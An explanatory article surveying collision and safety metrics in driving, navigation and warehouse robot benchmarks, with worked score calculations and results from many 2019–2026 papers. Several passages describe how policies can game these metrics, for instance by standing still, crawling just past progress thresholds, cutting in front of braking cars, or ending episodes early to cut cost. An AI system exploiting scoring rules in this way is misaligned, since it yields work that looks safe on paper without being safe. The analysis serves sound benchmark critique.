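- C, for comfort, is 1 if measures such as acceleration stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and does everything else correctly scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 92 out of 100. If it also hits a cone, the score halves to 46. If it hits a pedestrian and is at fault, the score is zero.

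The formula requires no minimum progress, so a car can earn points for standing still. Suppose it starts the scene stationary inside the drivable area and stays there. NAVSIM ignores collisions that happen while the test car is stationary, so NC is 1, and DAC is also 1. The car should normally pass the time-to-collision test because it is not driving towards anything, and it has no acceleration to make passengers uncomfortable. Progress is 0, so the score is (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or about 58 out of 100.

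That is the score for one favourable scene. A car that starts the scene at speed has to brake first, and if it brakes too hard, it loses the comfort points and its score drops to 5/12, or 42. A planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) averages about 94. A baseline car that drives straight ahead at constant speed averages 22 on NAVSIM's training scenes, even though the designers removed the scenes in which this baseline did well.

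The second version of the benchmark gives a stationary car more points in a single scene. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), it adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights, and two weighted terms, lane keeping (LK) and extended comfort (EC). The weighted part becomes:

(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

A stationary car in the middle of its lane can pass every check except progress, which gives it a score of 11/16, or about 69 out of 100. The final score also depends on follow-up scenes. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the benchmark averages the scores for these scenes, giving more weight to those that start closer to the endpoint of the planner's path, and multiplies the result by the score for the first scene. A stationary car that earned 11/16 at both stages would therefore finish with about 47. The second version of the benchmark also waives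 any penalty that the recorded human driver would have incurred, so the score depends partly on the human's path.

*S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the NAVSIM formula to averages over the whole dataset, because the benchmark multiplies the terms within each scene before averaging. On the unfiltered scenes, the constant-speed car's published averages are 93.1 for collisions, 89.7 for drivable area, 88.8 for time to collision, 100 for comfort and 73.3 for progress. The formula gives 70 from these averages, but the car's actual score is 78.7. A crash can lower several terms in the same scene, but the scene's score can only fall to zero once, so applying the formula to averages counts the same failure repeatedly.

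### nuPlan's progress and fault rules

NAVSIM's score is adapted from the closed-loop score of nuPlan, which runs scenes of 15 seconds and lets the planner revise its path as it goes. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out the formula:

score = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SC + 2·C) / 16

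SC measures compliance with the speed limit. DDC (driving direction) falls to 0.5 if the car drives more than 2 metres into oncoming traffic and to 0 beyond 6 metres. MP (making progress), the term NAVSIM lacks, is zero unless the car covers more than 20% of the distance the recorded human driver covered along the route.

A car that never moves therefore scores zero in most scenes, but not at a red light. According to its official documentation, nuPlan counts any distance under 0.1 metres as 0.1 metres, for both the test car and the human. If the human stayed still, a stationary test car gets a ratio of 0.1/0.1 and full marks for progress. The stationary car keeps its score only if the human moved less than half a metre, because at half a metre the ratio is 0.1/0.5, or exactly 20%, which is not enough.

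The progress rule stops a planner from scoring well by standing still, but it does little to stop one from scoring well by crawling. The table gives scores for a car that makes no other mistake, in a scene where the reference distance for progress is several metres or more. That reference is the estimated maximum safe progress in NAVSIM and the human driver's distance in nuPlan.

| Share of reference progress | NAVSIM, version 1 | nuPlan |
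|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 0 |
| 21% | 67 | 75 |
| 50% | 79 | 84 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

In nuPlan, a car that makes 19% of the human driver's progress scores zero, while one that makes 21% and is otherwise faultless scores 75. In tests by Karnchanachari and colleagues with reactive traffic, a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) scored 76 and UrbanDriver, a trained planner, scored 67. A planner that made only 21% of the human's progress in every scene, but had no other faults, would nearly match the IDM planner and beat UrbanDriver.

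A crash sets the score for its scene to zero, but averaging over scenes lets a planner make up for crashes with speed. Suppose a cautious planner never crashes and makes 80% of the human's progress in every scene. It averages (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or 93.75 out of 100. A faster planner that makes full progress but causes a crash in 5% of scenes averages 95. The two would tie at a crash rate of 6.25%, so the formula treats that crash rate as equivalent to losing 20% of the human's progress in every scene. At 5%, the faster planner causes one crash for every five minutes of simulated driving, though many of the scenes are deliberately difficult, so this does not predict its crash rate on ordinary roads.

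nuPlan counts only collisions that are the test car's fault. The test car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front bumper hits a moving road user, or if it has a side collision while not fully inside one lane. It is not at fault if it is stationary or another vehicle hits it from behind. This rule is sensible for log replay, in which the cars behind cannot brake to avoid the test car.

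The same rule can leave dangerous driving unpenalized. If the test car pulls sharply into a lane just in front of a faster vehicle and that vehicle hits its rear bumper, nuPlan classifies this as a rear collision and does not count it as the test car's fault. The time-to-collision term does little to penalize the cut-in, since it ignores vehicles approaching from behind. IDM cars usually brake in time, so cutting in front of one may not lower the score at all.

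The rules can also be too harsh. In their 2023 supplement, Dauner and colleagues note that the planner has access only to what the recording vehicle could detect. An object can therefore appear directly in front of the test car when the recording vehicle first detects it, and the benchmark may count an unavoidable crash as the planner's fault. Although nuPlan calculates the energy of each at-fault collision, the score uses only the number of collisions and the kind of road user or object involved, so a slow bump into another car gets the same zero as a high-speed crash.

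### Collisions per step, episode, kilometre or task

A collision count means little unless the researcher divides it by a quantity such as hours or deliveries. C has four times as many collisions per hour as B, but only 1.6 times as many per delivery (0.04 versus 0.025). A completed no deliveries, so its rate per delivery is undefined.

Whether to divide collisions by tasks or by hours depends on which is fixed in deployment. If the hospital needs 400 deliveries a day, collisions per task are the right comparison. B takes 10 hours to make them and has 10 collisions, while C takes 4 hours and has 16. If the robot will run all day however many tasks it completes, collisions per hour are more informative.

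Vehicle collisions are often counted per unit of distance, but an agent can lower this rate by driving farther than necessary. Suppose each delivery takes 50 metres by the shortest route. B then has 0.5 collisions per kilometre and C has 0.8. If C took detours that doubled its distance, and still had 4 collisions and 100 deliveries per hour, its rate would drop to 0.4 and it would look safer than B. If collisions are instead totalled per episode, an agent can lower its total by travelling less.

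Cost per episode also depends on how long the episode lasts. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that an agent may learn to end episodes early, if the environment allows it, and so get a low cost. A robot that ends a 1,000-step episode after 100 steps has a tenth of the usual time to hit anything. Cost per step corrects for this, but it depends on how many steps the simulator runs per second, and it does not distinguish one long scrape from many brief touches. The same paper proposes an additional measure for training, based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

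Benchmarks differ on what counts as one collision. If a robot scrapes along a trolley for three seconds in a simulator that runs ten steps per second, a Safety Gym cost function adds 30 to the total. nuPlan would count the same contact as one collision and then remove the object from later checks. *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, from the documentation for the open-source driving simulator CARLA, describes a setting for how many frames an infraction must continue before it counts again. Two laboratories with different settings could report different totals for the same drive.

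### Averages that conceal rare disasters

Even with a suitable denominator, the average cost can be within budget while a few episodes have very high costs. To detect this, Tetteh and Fleming calculate the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth, its average just meets a budget of 25, but its CVaR is 250.

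They applied this measure to five standard training methods on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. For every combination of method and task they tested, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

Only one of those combinations, constrained policy optimization (CPO) on the PointGoal1 task, met the ordinary budget. Its average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Those episodes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total cost, and the rest averaged about 5.7. The policy also did little of its task, earning a reward of 2.9, while three of the other methods earned about 25. These figures come from only three training runs, and each run's tail estimate rests on ten episodes, so the exact values are uncertain.

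Counting bad episodes directly is easier to explain. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports how often an episode's cost exceeds the budget and how often it exceeds four times the budget. In the densest MetaDrive traffic tested, policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 39.2% of episodes and exceeded four times the budget in 31.6%, so most of the episodes that went over budget did so by a wide margin.

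Neither measure can detect a disaster that did not happen during the test. The MetaDrive experiments ran each trained policy for 50 episodes. Suppose a policy gets through all 50 without a collision, and let p be its true chance of a collision in any one episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of 50 clean ones is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

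(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

A policy with no collisions in 50 episodes could still have a collision rate of 5.8%, or about one episode in 17. A policy that collides in 5% of episodes has about a 1 in 13 chance of getting through 50 episodes without a collision.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean episodes gives an approximate upper limit on the collision rate. It takes about 300 clean episodes to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The calculation applies to one trained policy, so a robot trained from a different seed needs its own test. It also assumes that the test episodes resemble the ones the robot will face in use, so 3,000 clean episodes among scripted robots set no upper limit on how often the robot would hit people.

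## Training experiments in navigation and driving simulators

These benchmarks are meant for training several methods in the same environment and comparing the reward and cost of the trained policies. Constrained methods usually reduce cost substantially, but many still exceed the cost limit, and those that stay within it often lose most of their reward.

### Safety Gym's baseline results

Ray and colleagues trained five methods on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, with three seeds for each. The robots were Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which steers with two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with a cost budget of 25 per episode.

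Two of the five methods, PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), ignored cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added the adjustable penalty weight λ. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty from scratch before each update, using estimates of how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. The table gives each constrained method's return as a share of unconstrained PPO's return.

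| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 24% | 33% | 78% |
| Fewer hazards | 35% | 51% | 95% |
| More hazards | 13% | 15% | 62% |
| Point robot | 35% | 57% | 100% |
| Car robot | 37% | 37% | 79% |
| Doggo robot | 0% | 5% | 55% |

CPO's returns look best because it exceeded the cost budget. Across the 18 environments, its excess cost averaged 59% of PPO's, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian. If PPO averaged a cost of 125 on a task with a budget of 25, an excess of 2.6% would mean a cost of 27.6. The two Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the budget but gave up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return.

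CPO's failure surprised the researchers. Achiam, one of the three, had introduced the method in a 2017 paper, where it enforced constraints better than the Lagrangian approach. The researchers concluded that errors in CPO's estimates mattered more in these harder environments. They cautioned that they had tuned each method by hand and might not have found its best settings.

The results for Doggo are the worst in the table. The robot learned to walk and reach goals with unconstrained PPO, but earned no reward with PPO-Lagrangian. A legged robot has to learn to walk before it can steer around hazards, and a penalty that builds up in the meantime may discourage it from moving.

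The reward includes a bonus for moving towards the goal, so a robot can earn some of it without arriving, and a return of 24% does not mean that it completed 24% as many tasks. The table also mixes tasks with moving gremlins and tasks with only stationary hazards. Safety Gym returns a separate cost signal for each kind of hazard, so researchers could count gremlin collisions separately, but these experiments added all the costs together.

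### Buttons and gremlins in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues published results for each task for PPO and eight constrained methods, again with a cost limit of 25. In the Goal tasks, the robot drives to a series of targets among hazards that do not move by themselves. In the Button tasks, it must press the right buttons while avoiding gremlins. For the easier constrained level of each task, the next table shows the highest reward that any of the eight methods earned within the limit, as a share of PPO's reward, and PPO's cost as a multiple of the limit.

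| Robot | Best safe reward, Goal | Best safe reward, Button | PPO's cost, Goal | PPO's cost, Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29% | 10% | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Car | 55% | 1% | 2.4 | 16.1 |
| Doggo | 30% | 2% | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Point | 72% | 0% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Racecar | 119% | none met the limit | 4.3 | 13.7 |

Of the 40 combinations of robot and method, 25 met the limit in the Goal tasks and 13 did in the Button tasks. The policies that stayed within the limit in the Button tasks pressed hardly any buttons, so in effect no method learned to press them safely.

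The gremlins may not be the only reason the Button task was harder, because its environments also contain stationary hazards and wrong buttons, which add to the cost. The same cost limit was also much harder to meet in Button because unconstrained agents incurred far higher costs there. Meeting it required cutting PPO's cost by 45% to 77% in Goal and by 77% to 94% in Button. Running the Button task again with the gremlins frozen in place would show how much of the difficulty comes from their movement.

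The Racecar could reach 119% of PPO's reward only because PPO had not found the best policy, since a safety limit cannot raise the best achievable reward. PPO fell further short when the Point robot had to push a box, earning only 0.82 while one constrained method earned 4.35 within the limit. A percentage of PPO's reward therefore depends on how well PPO learned the task, as well as on how much the constraint reduced the reward.

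Most methods did much better on tasks without obstacles. Safety-Gymnasium includes six such tasks, in which a simulated body earns more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost above a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% on these tasks. Every constrained method met the limit on average across the six, although TRPO-Lagrangian reached 2.4 times the limit with the humanoid.

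Ji and colleagues also compared several implementations of the same method, and the results suggest that CPO's poor performance in 2019 was partly due to the code. When the Point robot had to reach goals, OpenAI's version of CPO earned 81% of PPO's reward at 2.0 times the cost limit, while the new version earned 78% at 1.1 times the limit. On the same task, OpenAI's version of PPO-Lagrangian earned 66% of PPO's reward and stayed well below the limit, while the new version earned 47% and exceeded the limit by half. CPO was therefore the safer of the two methods in the new version but not in OpenAI's.

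The modified Lagrangian method, which also responds to the current excess and the rate of change in cost, had mixed results as well. Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of its training far over the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did. But on the task where the Car had to reach goals, its final policy averaged 2.5 times the limit and earned almost no reward, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 43% of PPO's reward at 0.4 times the limit. All these figures come from ten evaluation runs per method, so narrow passes and failures are weak evidence.

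### Ghosts and intruders in GUARD

GUARD allows a cleaner test of how hazard movement affects training, because its robots have to reach goals among either eight stationary hazards or eight moving ones, called ghosts, with the same cost rule for both. Zhao and colleagues trained nine kinds of robot, from Point to a drone, for 6 million steps, or 30 million for two of the legged ones. They used two seeds and set the target cost at zero.

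No method reached zero cost in either version. In the tables from Zhao and colleagues, ghosts raised the final cost per episode of unconstrained TRPO for eight of the nine robots, with increases ranging from under 1% for a two-legged walker to more than threefold for a six-jointed arm. The cost fell from 7.5 to 6.8 for the other robot, Point, although Zhao and colleagues wrote that it rose for every robot.

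TRPO-Lagrangian performed fairly well among the ghosts. The median robot had 38% of unconstrained TRPO's cost and 60% of its reward among stationary hazards, compared with 29% of the cost and 53% of the reward among ghosts. So the constrained method removed a larger share of the cost when the hazards moved, and lost only slightly more of the reward.

This result is very different from the collapse in the Button tasks. The scripts may explain part of the difference, since ghosts usually stop before reaching the robot, while gremlins never yield to it. But the robots, tasks and cost targets also differed, and two seeds are too few to rule out luck.

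The choice of cost limit matters here too. With stationary hazards, unconstrained TRPO's average cost per episode was between 1.7 and 23.9, depending on the robot. It would have met Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 on all nine robots without any safety training. With ghosts, it would have met that limit on seven.

One safety method, the "safety layer", replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest action that a second model predicts to be safe. The second model assumes that cost changes linearly with the action. The layer reduced the drone's cost from 1.7 to 0.2 among stationary hazards, but it raised the four-legged Ant's cost from 8 to 46. Small changes in leg torque can have large and irregular effects on where a walking robot ends up, so the linear prediction was often wrong, and the layer could replace a safe action with an unsafe one.

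In another task, called Defense, scripted agents are part of the job. Intruders head for a protected circle, and the robot earns more for keeping them farther from it. Each intruder follows a simple rule:

- If it is outside the permitted area, it moves towards the centre.
- If it is inside the area and close to the robot, it moves directly away from the robot.
- Otherwise, it heads for the centre.

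The robot can thus drive an intruder off by approaching it, but must do so among eight stationary hazards. Without a constraint, Point earned a reward of 71.8 at a cost of 37.5, about five times its cost when it only had to reach goals. TRPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to 1.2, but the reward fell to −12.2, so the robot largely stopped defending the circle. Projection-based CPO (PCPO), a variant that moves the policy back towards the constraint after each update, earned a reward of 19.1 at a cost of 1.9.

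Robot arms on a fixed base had much less trouble with the same task. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the six-jointed arm kept 92% of its unconstrained reward while its cost fell from 56.5 to 1.0. The only result with exactly zero cost in all these experiments came from a drone in the Defense task, and it also had the lowest reward of any method on that drone.

### Crashes and completed trips in MetaDrive

MetaDrive provides a more realistic environment. It builds maps by joining blocks of road, such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, and fills them with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The learning agent receives 240 distance readings with a range of 50 metres, its own speed, heading and steering angle, and the direction of the next checkpoints on its route. It controls the steering, accelerator and brake.

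The agent earns reward at every step for the distance it moves along its lane, with a small bonus for speed, and another 10 points if it arrives. In the safety experiments by Li and colleagues, which put cones and other obstacles on the roads, the trip continued after a crash, but the agent incurred a cost of 1 for every step it spent in collision with a vehicle, obstacle, pavement or building. The cost limit was 1 per trip.

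They trained each method for 500,000 steps with five seeds and tested it on maps not used in training. Besides PPO and CPO, they used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. The last two methods in the table learned only from 36,000 recorded steps by human drivers, who had completed 97% of their trips.

| Method | Reward | Cost per trip | Trips completed |
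|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 327 | 3.4 | 80% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 324 | 1.9 | 71% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 197 | 3.3 | 21% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 270 | 1.8 | 48% |
| CPO | 194 | 1.7 | 21% |
| Behaviour cloning | 102 | 1.0 | 1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 156 | 6.8 | 11% |

None of the three constrained methods met the limit. SAC-Lagrangian came closest to a useful compromise, with 44% lower cost than SAC with a fixed penalty but a trip completion rate nine percentage points lower. It also avoided the surge in cost that the fixed-penalty version had while it was learning fastest.

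There was no trade-off for PPO, because the Lagrangian version had a higher reward and a lower cost than the fixed-penalty version and completed more than twice as many trips. The fixed penalty may just have been a poor choice for PPO. Training also lasted only a twentieth as many steps as it did for Safety Gym's simpler robots, which favours a method like SAC that reuses its experience. CPO's completion rate varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 29 percentage points around an average of 21%) that its ranking means little.

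Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded drivers, matched the cost limit almost exactly but completed only 1% of trips. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from the same recordings and deliberately gives low estimates to actions missing from them, had the highest cost of all. Neither method produced a usable policy, although both were safe during training because neither controlled a car.

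PPO-Lagrangian earned 82% as much reward as SAC with a fixed penalty but completed only 60% as many trips, so reward alone understates the gap between them. An agent that drives most of the route and then leaves the road keeps nearly all of its reward, because the 10 points for arriving are a small part of the total.

The costs are harder to interpret because a step in contact with a scripted car or a traffic cone counts as 1, and the table does not report the two separately. A policy could have learned to handle traffic well and still hit many cones, or the reverse. MetaDrive's cost rule also does not account for who was at fault. Its generated roads had no pedestrians or cyclists, so these policies never encountered the road users that are hardest to script.

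### Denser traffic and stricter limits

In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made MetaDrive harder by doubling the traffic density, and they assigned a cost to every step in which the car was off the road. They considered a cost budget like Safety Gym's unsuitable for driving, where any unsafe step could be a disaster, so they aimed for zero cost at every step.

SafeRL-Kit set a cost limit of 0.1 because most of its methods needed a positive limit in practice. It discounted costs by 1% per step, so a policy certain to crash once, 230 steps into the trip, would satisfy the limit when measured from the start, with a cost of 0.99^230, or just under 0.1. The Lagrangian method makes the limit somewhat less lenient by averaging the estimated cost over many stored moments, including some shortly before a crash. The two benchmarks add up costs differently, so a limit of 0.1 in SafeRL-Kit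 is not ten times as strict as a limit of 1 in the original MetaDrive experiments.

Zhang and colleagues compared five methods that reuse stored experience. One of them, Recovery RL, trains one policy to drive and another to take over when the estimated chance of a future violation passes a threshold. The original version assumed that an episode ends at the first unsafe step. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained that way could not learn to drive properly, presumably because early crashes left them with too little practice. They therefore let episodes continue after unsafe steps, as MetaDrive's designers had done in their safety tasks. This helps the agent learn, but the simulated car then drives on after crashes that would have ended a real trip.

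Their own method, Exact Penalty Optimization, returns to a fixed penalty weight. The penalty is zero while the estimated cost is under the limit and five times the excess above it, so making an already safe policy more cautious does not reduce the penalty. They found this simple rule surprisingly effective and robust in both of their driving tasks, the other of which involves a race car with a speed limit. As with any comparison run by a method's inventors, the result would be more convincing if another group had tuned the competing methods.

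Newer benchmarks, such as HASARD and CRAX, change the hazards and the scale of the experiments, but they still compare several training methods in the same environment.

### New maps with the same drivers

All these experiments allow a fair comparison of training methods, since each method faces the same hazards and scoring. They are much weaker evidence of how a trained policy would behave around agents that follow other rules, because the agents' scripts are usually the same in training and testing. MetaDrive's experiments on new maps come closest to addressing this limitation.

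Li and colleagues trained SAC and PPO agents on varying numbers of generated maps, then tested them on other generated maps. Agents trained on a single map did well on it but much worse on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, the agents completed more trips on the new maps and crashed or left the road less often, until their test results matched their training results.

Safety followed the same pattern. With few training maps, both PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a fixed penalty could have a low safety cost in training and a high one on new maps. An agent that satisfies a constraint on familiar roads may therefore violate it on unfamiliar ones. Training on more maps narrowed the gap, and the easiest remedy in a simulator is to generate more of them.

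But the cars on the new maps still followed the IDM, so an agent that had learned to cut in front of cars that brake at once could keep doing so.

Li and colleagues also took PPO agents trained on generated maps and tested them on 100 real scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. Training on more generated maps did not improve the results, which they attributed to differences between simulated and real data. Mixing real scenes into a training set of 100 did help. SAC agents trained only on real scenes also improved with more scenes. With more than 100 training scenes, these agents did slightly better on the test scenes than in training, probably because people had selected the test scenes by hand and left the faulty recordings in the training set.

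The Waymo scenes had real road layouts, and their cars repeated recorded movements instead of braking for the agent. The agents may have failed to improve because the roads were unfamiliar, because the other cars no longer gave way, or both. An experiment could separate these explanations, since MetaDrive can put IDM cars on the Waymo roads. If agents trained on generated maps did well there, the replayed traffic would be the likely cause, but if they still did badly, the roads would be at least part of it.

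## Warehouse, factory and workplace simulations

A warehouse robot gets a new order as soon as it finishes the last one, so its operator cares more about throughput, the number of orders or tasks completed per hour, than about the share of trips completed. Time the robot spends waiting for another robot directly lowers throughput, so it is easy to measure how much caution slows the work.

The underlying problem is called lifelong pathfinding, in which many robots move through a shared space and each gets a new destination when it reaches its old one. In most of these studies every robot runs the same policy, so there is no single learning agent surrounded by scripted ones. But hand-written rules usually decide what happens when two robots try to enter the same space.

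### Warehouse policies written as code

Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, improved a policy by trial and error, as reinforcement learning does, but the policy was an ordinary program, not a neural network. AI coding agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex, proposed and wrote changes to the program, tested them in a simulated warehouse, and studied the logs to find what was delaying the robots. Each new version first had to pass tests for collisions, deadlocks and computing time. Short simulations then eliminated weak versions, and longer ones with several seeds confirmed any improvement. People set the goals and steered the search, which took about 178 hours and $4,800 of model use.

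A single finished program controls the whole fleet, so nothing learns once the robots are running. Before a robot moves, the program calculates the volume the robot will sweep through. It approves the movement only if that volume does not overlap a stationary robot or the volume of any movement in progress. When two robots need the same space, the one with the older task generally has priority, and the other waits, goes around or moves out of the way.

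The program also checks that it could still bring every robot back to a set of reserved positions on the floor. From there it can shuffle the robots like the tiles of a sliding puzzle. One layout has 17 such positions for 16 robots, so one is free when all the robots are in position. If the same task remains the oldest unfinished one for too long, the program pauses normal traffic and uses this shuffle to complete it.

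Eder and colleagues proved that under these rules the robots never collide and eventually finish every task that the system does not withdraw or replace. The proof assumes that the checks are coded correctly and that every movement finishes. If a robot broke down in an aisle, the others would still not hit it, but they might never complete some orders. The proof does not cover people who walk into the aisle.

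The main comparison used a warehouse layout from KNAPP, a warehouse automation company whose staff co-wrote the paper. With 65 robots, the new program completed 775 orders per hour and KNAPP's own software completed 488, a gain of 58.9%. The new program also outperformed KNAPP's software on five other KNAPP layouts, but the company had not tuned its software for those layouts, so these results are weak evidence of an advantage.

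The researchers then ran the program unchanged on an artificial layout with 16 robots. Over eight runs it averaged 16.98 orders per hour per robot, or about 272 for the fleet, with no logged collisions. If each run lasted two hours, as in the main comparison, the robots completed about 4,350 orders in total. The rule of thumb for clean episodes then gives an upper limit of roughly one collision per 1,450 orders. This limit is of little interest because the program should make collisions between its own robots impossible, so their absence mainly confirms that the code does what the proof requires.

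The throughput figure is also easy to misread because it depends on how far the robots have to travel. The shortest route for an order averaged 32 metres in the artificial layout and 74 metres in the KNAPP warehouse with the lowest rate, 9.52 orders per hour per robot. Multiplying route length by order rate gives 547 metres of useful travel per robot per hour in the artificial layout and 706 in the KNAPP warehouse, even though the KNAPP robots completed fewer orders per hour.

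An early version of the program moved the robots almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Later versions reached about 350 orders per hour, then 440, 631 and finally 775. Every version had to avoid collisions to be accepted, so a collision count could not have distinguished the best from the worst.

The same method did well on a much more crowded problem from the League of Robot Runners, a pathfinding competition. In its densest test, 800 robots share a grid with only 819 free cells, and two robots may not enter the same cell or swap places. The program completed 4,253 tasks in 2,000 steps, 35% more than the better of the two leading competition entries. Some of the early progress came from having robots turn towards their next move while they waited.

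### A learning robot and a moving forklift

In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026), a small robot with an arm collects and delivers items in a simulated warehouse while a larger forklift moves around. Only the small robot learns. It observes the forklift's position and velocity but has no model of how the forklift will move. If the two come unsafely close, the robot makes an emergency stop. The paper does not describe the forklift's rules, so it is unclear whether the forklift would ever brake for the robot.

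The robot has three trained controllers, for moving, grasping and placing. A hand-written decision structure called a behaviour tree selects which one is active. Rietz and colleagues added a filter that blocks an action if a separate network estimates that it would eventually undo a finished step, for example by dropping the item, or bring the robot too close to the forklift. The table gives results for 1,000 test episodes per method.

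| Training method | Succeeded | Timed out | Came unsafely close |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78% | 3% | 37.7% |
| No constraint, filter added afterwards | 44% | 31% | 34.4% |
| Fixed penalty | 83% | 1% | 43.5% |
| Fixed penalty, filter added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 27.3% |
| Filter used during training | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

Training with the filter gave the best result on every measure. Adding the filter to the unconstrained controllers after training reduced success by 34 percentage points and unsafe episodes by only 3. Rietz and colleagues explain that a controller may have learned to finish the job by dropping the item from an unsafe height. When the filter blocks that, the controller has no other way to finish and runs out of time.

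The 93% success rate includes some dangerous episodes. The best method came unsafely close in 19.3% of episodes but failed in only 7%, so at least 12.3% were both unsafe and successful. Between 73.7% and 80.7% of its episodes were therefore both safe and successful, while no other method could have exceeded 72.7%. These rates are per attempt and do not measure how many items the robot would deliver in an hour.

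### When the simulator forbids collisions

In many pathfinding simulators, robots cannot collide at all. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Centralized–Distributed Control for Lifelong MAPF over Wireless Connections*, trained policies for fleets of 32 to 256 robots on a grid. Every robot runs the same trained policy, and a central server, also trained, sends corrections to some of them when the wireless link works. Each robot proposes a move, and a "safety arbitration layer" in the simulator then applies fixed rules:

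- A robot that tries to enter a wall stays where it is.
- Two robots that try to swap places both stay where they are.
- If several robots try to enter the same free cell, one of them gets in and the rest stay.
- A robot cannot enter a cell whose occupant is staying there.

Even a policy that moved at random would have no collisions under these rules. A robot that tries a reckless move loses its turn instead. The main measure is the number of tasks the fleet completes in 128 steps. Cao and colleagues point out that differences between methods come from what the robots try to do before arbitration.

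Throughput is a poor substitute for a collision count. Suppose a delivery takes 20 moves and the simulator blocks one in ten attempted moves because another robot is in the way. The delivery then takes about 22 steps. Throughput falls by 10%, which looks like a minor inefficiency in a results table, but the robot attempted about two unsafe moves per delivery. In a real corridor where nothing blocks such moves, each one could cause a crash.

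The policy has a reason to avoid blocked moves. In Cao and colleagues' example training settings, it loses 10 points for a blocked move and 1 for waiting, and gains 100 for reaching a destination. The simulator also records each blocked move and its cause, so researchers could easily publish the number of blocked moves next to the number of completed tasks.

Cao and colleagues defend arbitration by arguing that practical controllers also apply safety rules to a robot's proposed actions. This is a fair point if the real warehouse has such a controller. But their study concerns robots with unreliable wireless links, while the simulated arbitration always has access to every robot's proposed action. A real version would need dependable links or good sensors on each robot, and could fail when those did.

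*Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022) lets several robots enter the same grid cell and penalizes the planner for each collision. The paper says this choice was mainly for mathematical convenience, but it also means that a collision count of zero depends on the planner's choices, since the simulator doesn't prevent collisions.

### Action filters in RWARE and human-robot-gym

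RWARE, short for Robotic Warehouse, is a widely used grid simulator in which robots fetch requested shelves. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues built it to study how teams learn when rewards are rare, not safety (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). It holds up to 20 robots by default, all of them learning agents. A robot can turn, move forward, or load and unload a shelf, and by default it sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it.

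With such a narrow view, robots will sometimes try to enter the same cell. Two robots that face each other across one empty cell are two cells apart, so neither can see the other, and both may move into the gap. The simulator resolves the conflict, as it does in the study by Cao and colleagues.

RWARE already prevents contact, so *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses it to test a different safety rule. An empty robot must not stay in the cell directly ahead of a queuing robot that carries a requested shelf. Two robots learn in 200-step episodes and earn rewards only for deliveries. A filter called a shield removes forbidden actions from each robot's options before it chooses.

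The usual filter gives each robot its own list of allowed actions, and an action is on the list only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a narrow doorway. Each can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to go. Since either robot might go, the filter forbids both from going, and neither gets through. The problem is worse in the RWARE queue, where sometimes no action is safe against everything the other robot might do, so the list is empty.

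Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts. If one robot's filter makes it wait at the doorway, the other's filter can let its own robot go. Before training, their program checks each set of commitments as a whole and keeps only the sets that guarantee the safety rule. For RWARE, it considered 1,369 sets and certified 16. During training, a selection procedure favours the certified sets under which the team earns the most reward. The guarantee depends on every robot keeping its part of the contract, so it would not hold if an older scripted robot or a person replaced one of them.

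*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) simulates a robot arm that works next to a person on tasks such as lifting a board together or handing over an object. The arm learns, while the simulated person follows motion-capture recordings. A plain recording would continue even if the robot was late, so the simulator makes the person appear to wait by moving back and forth through a short stretch of the recording until the robot has done its part.

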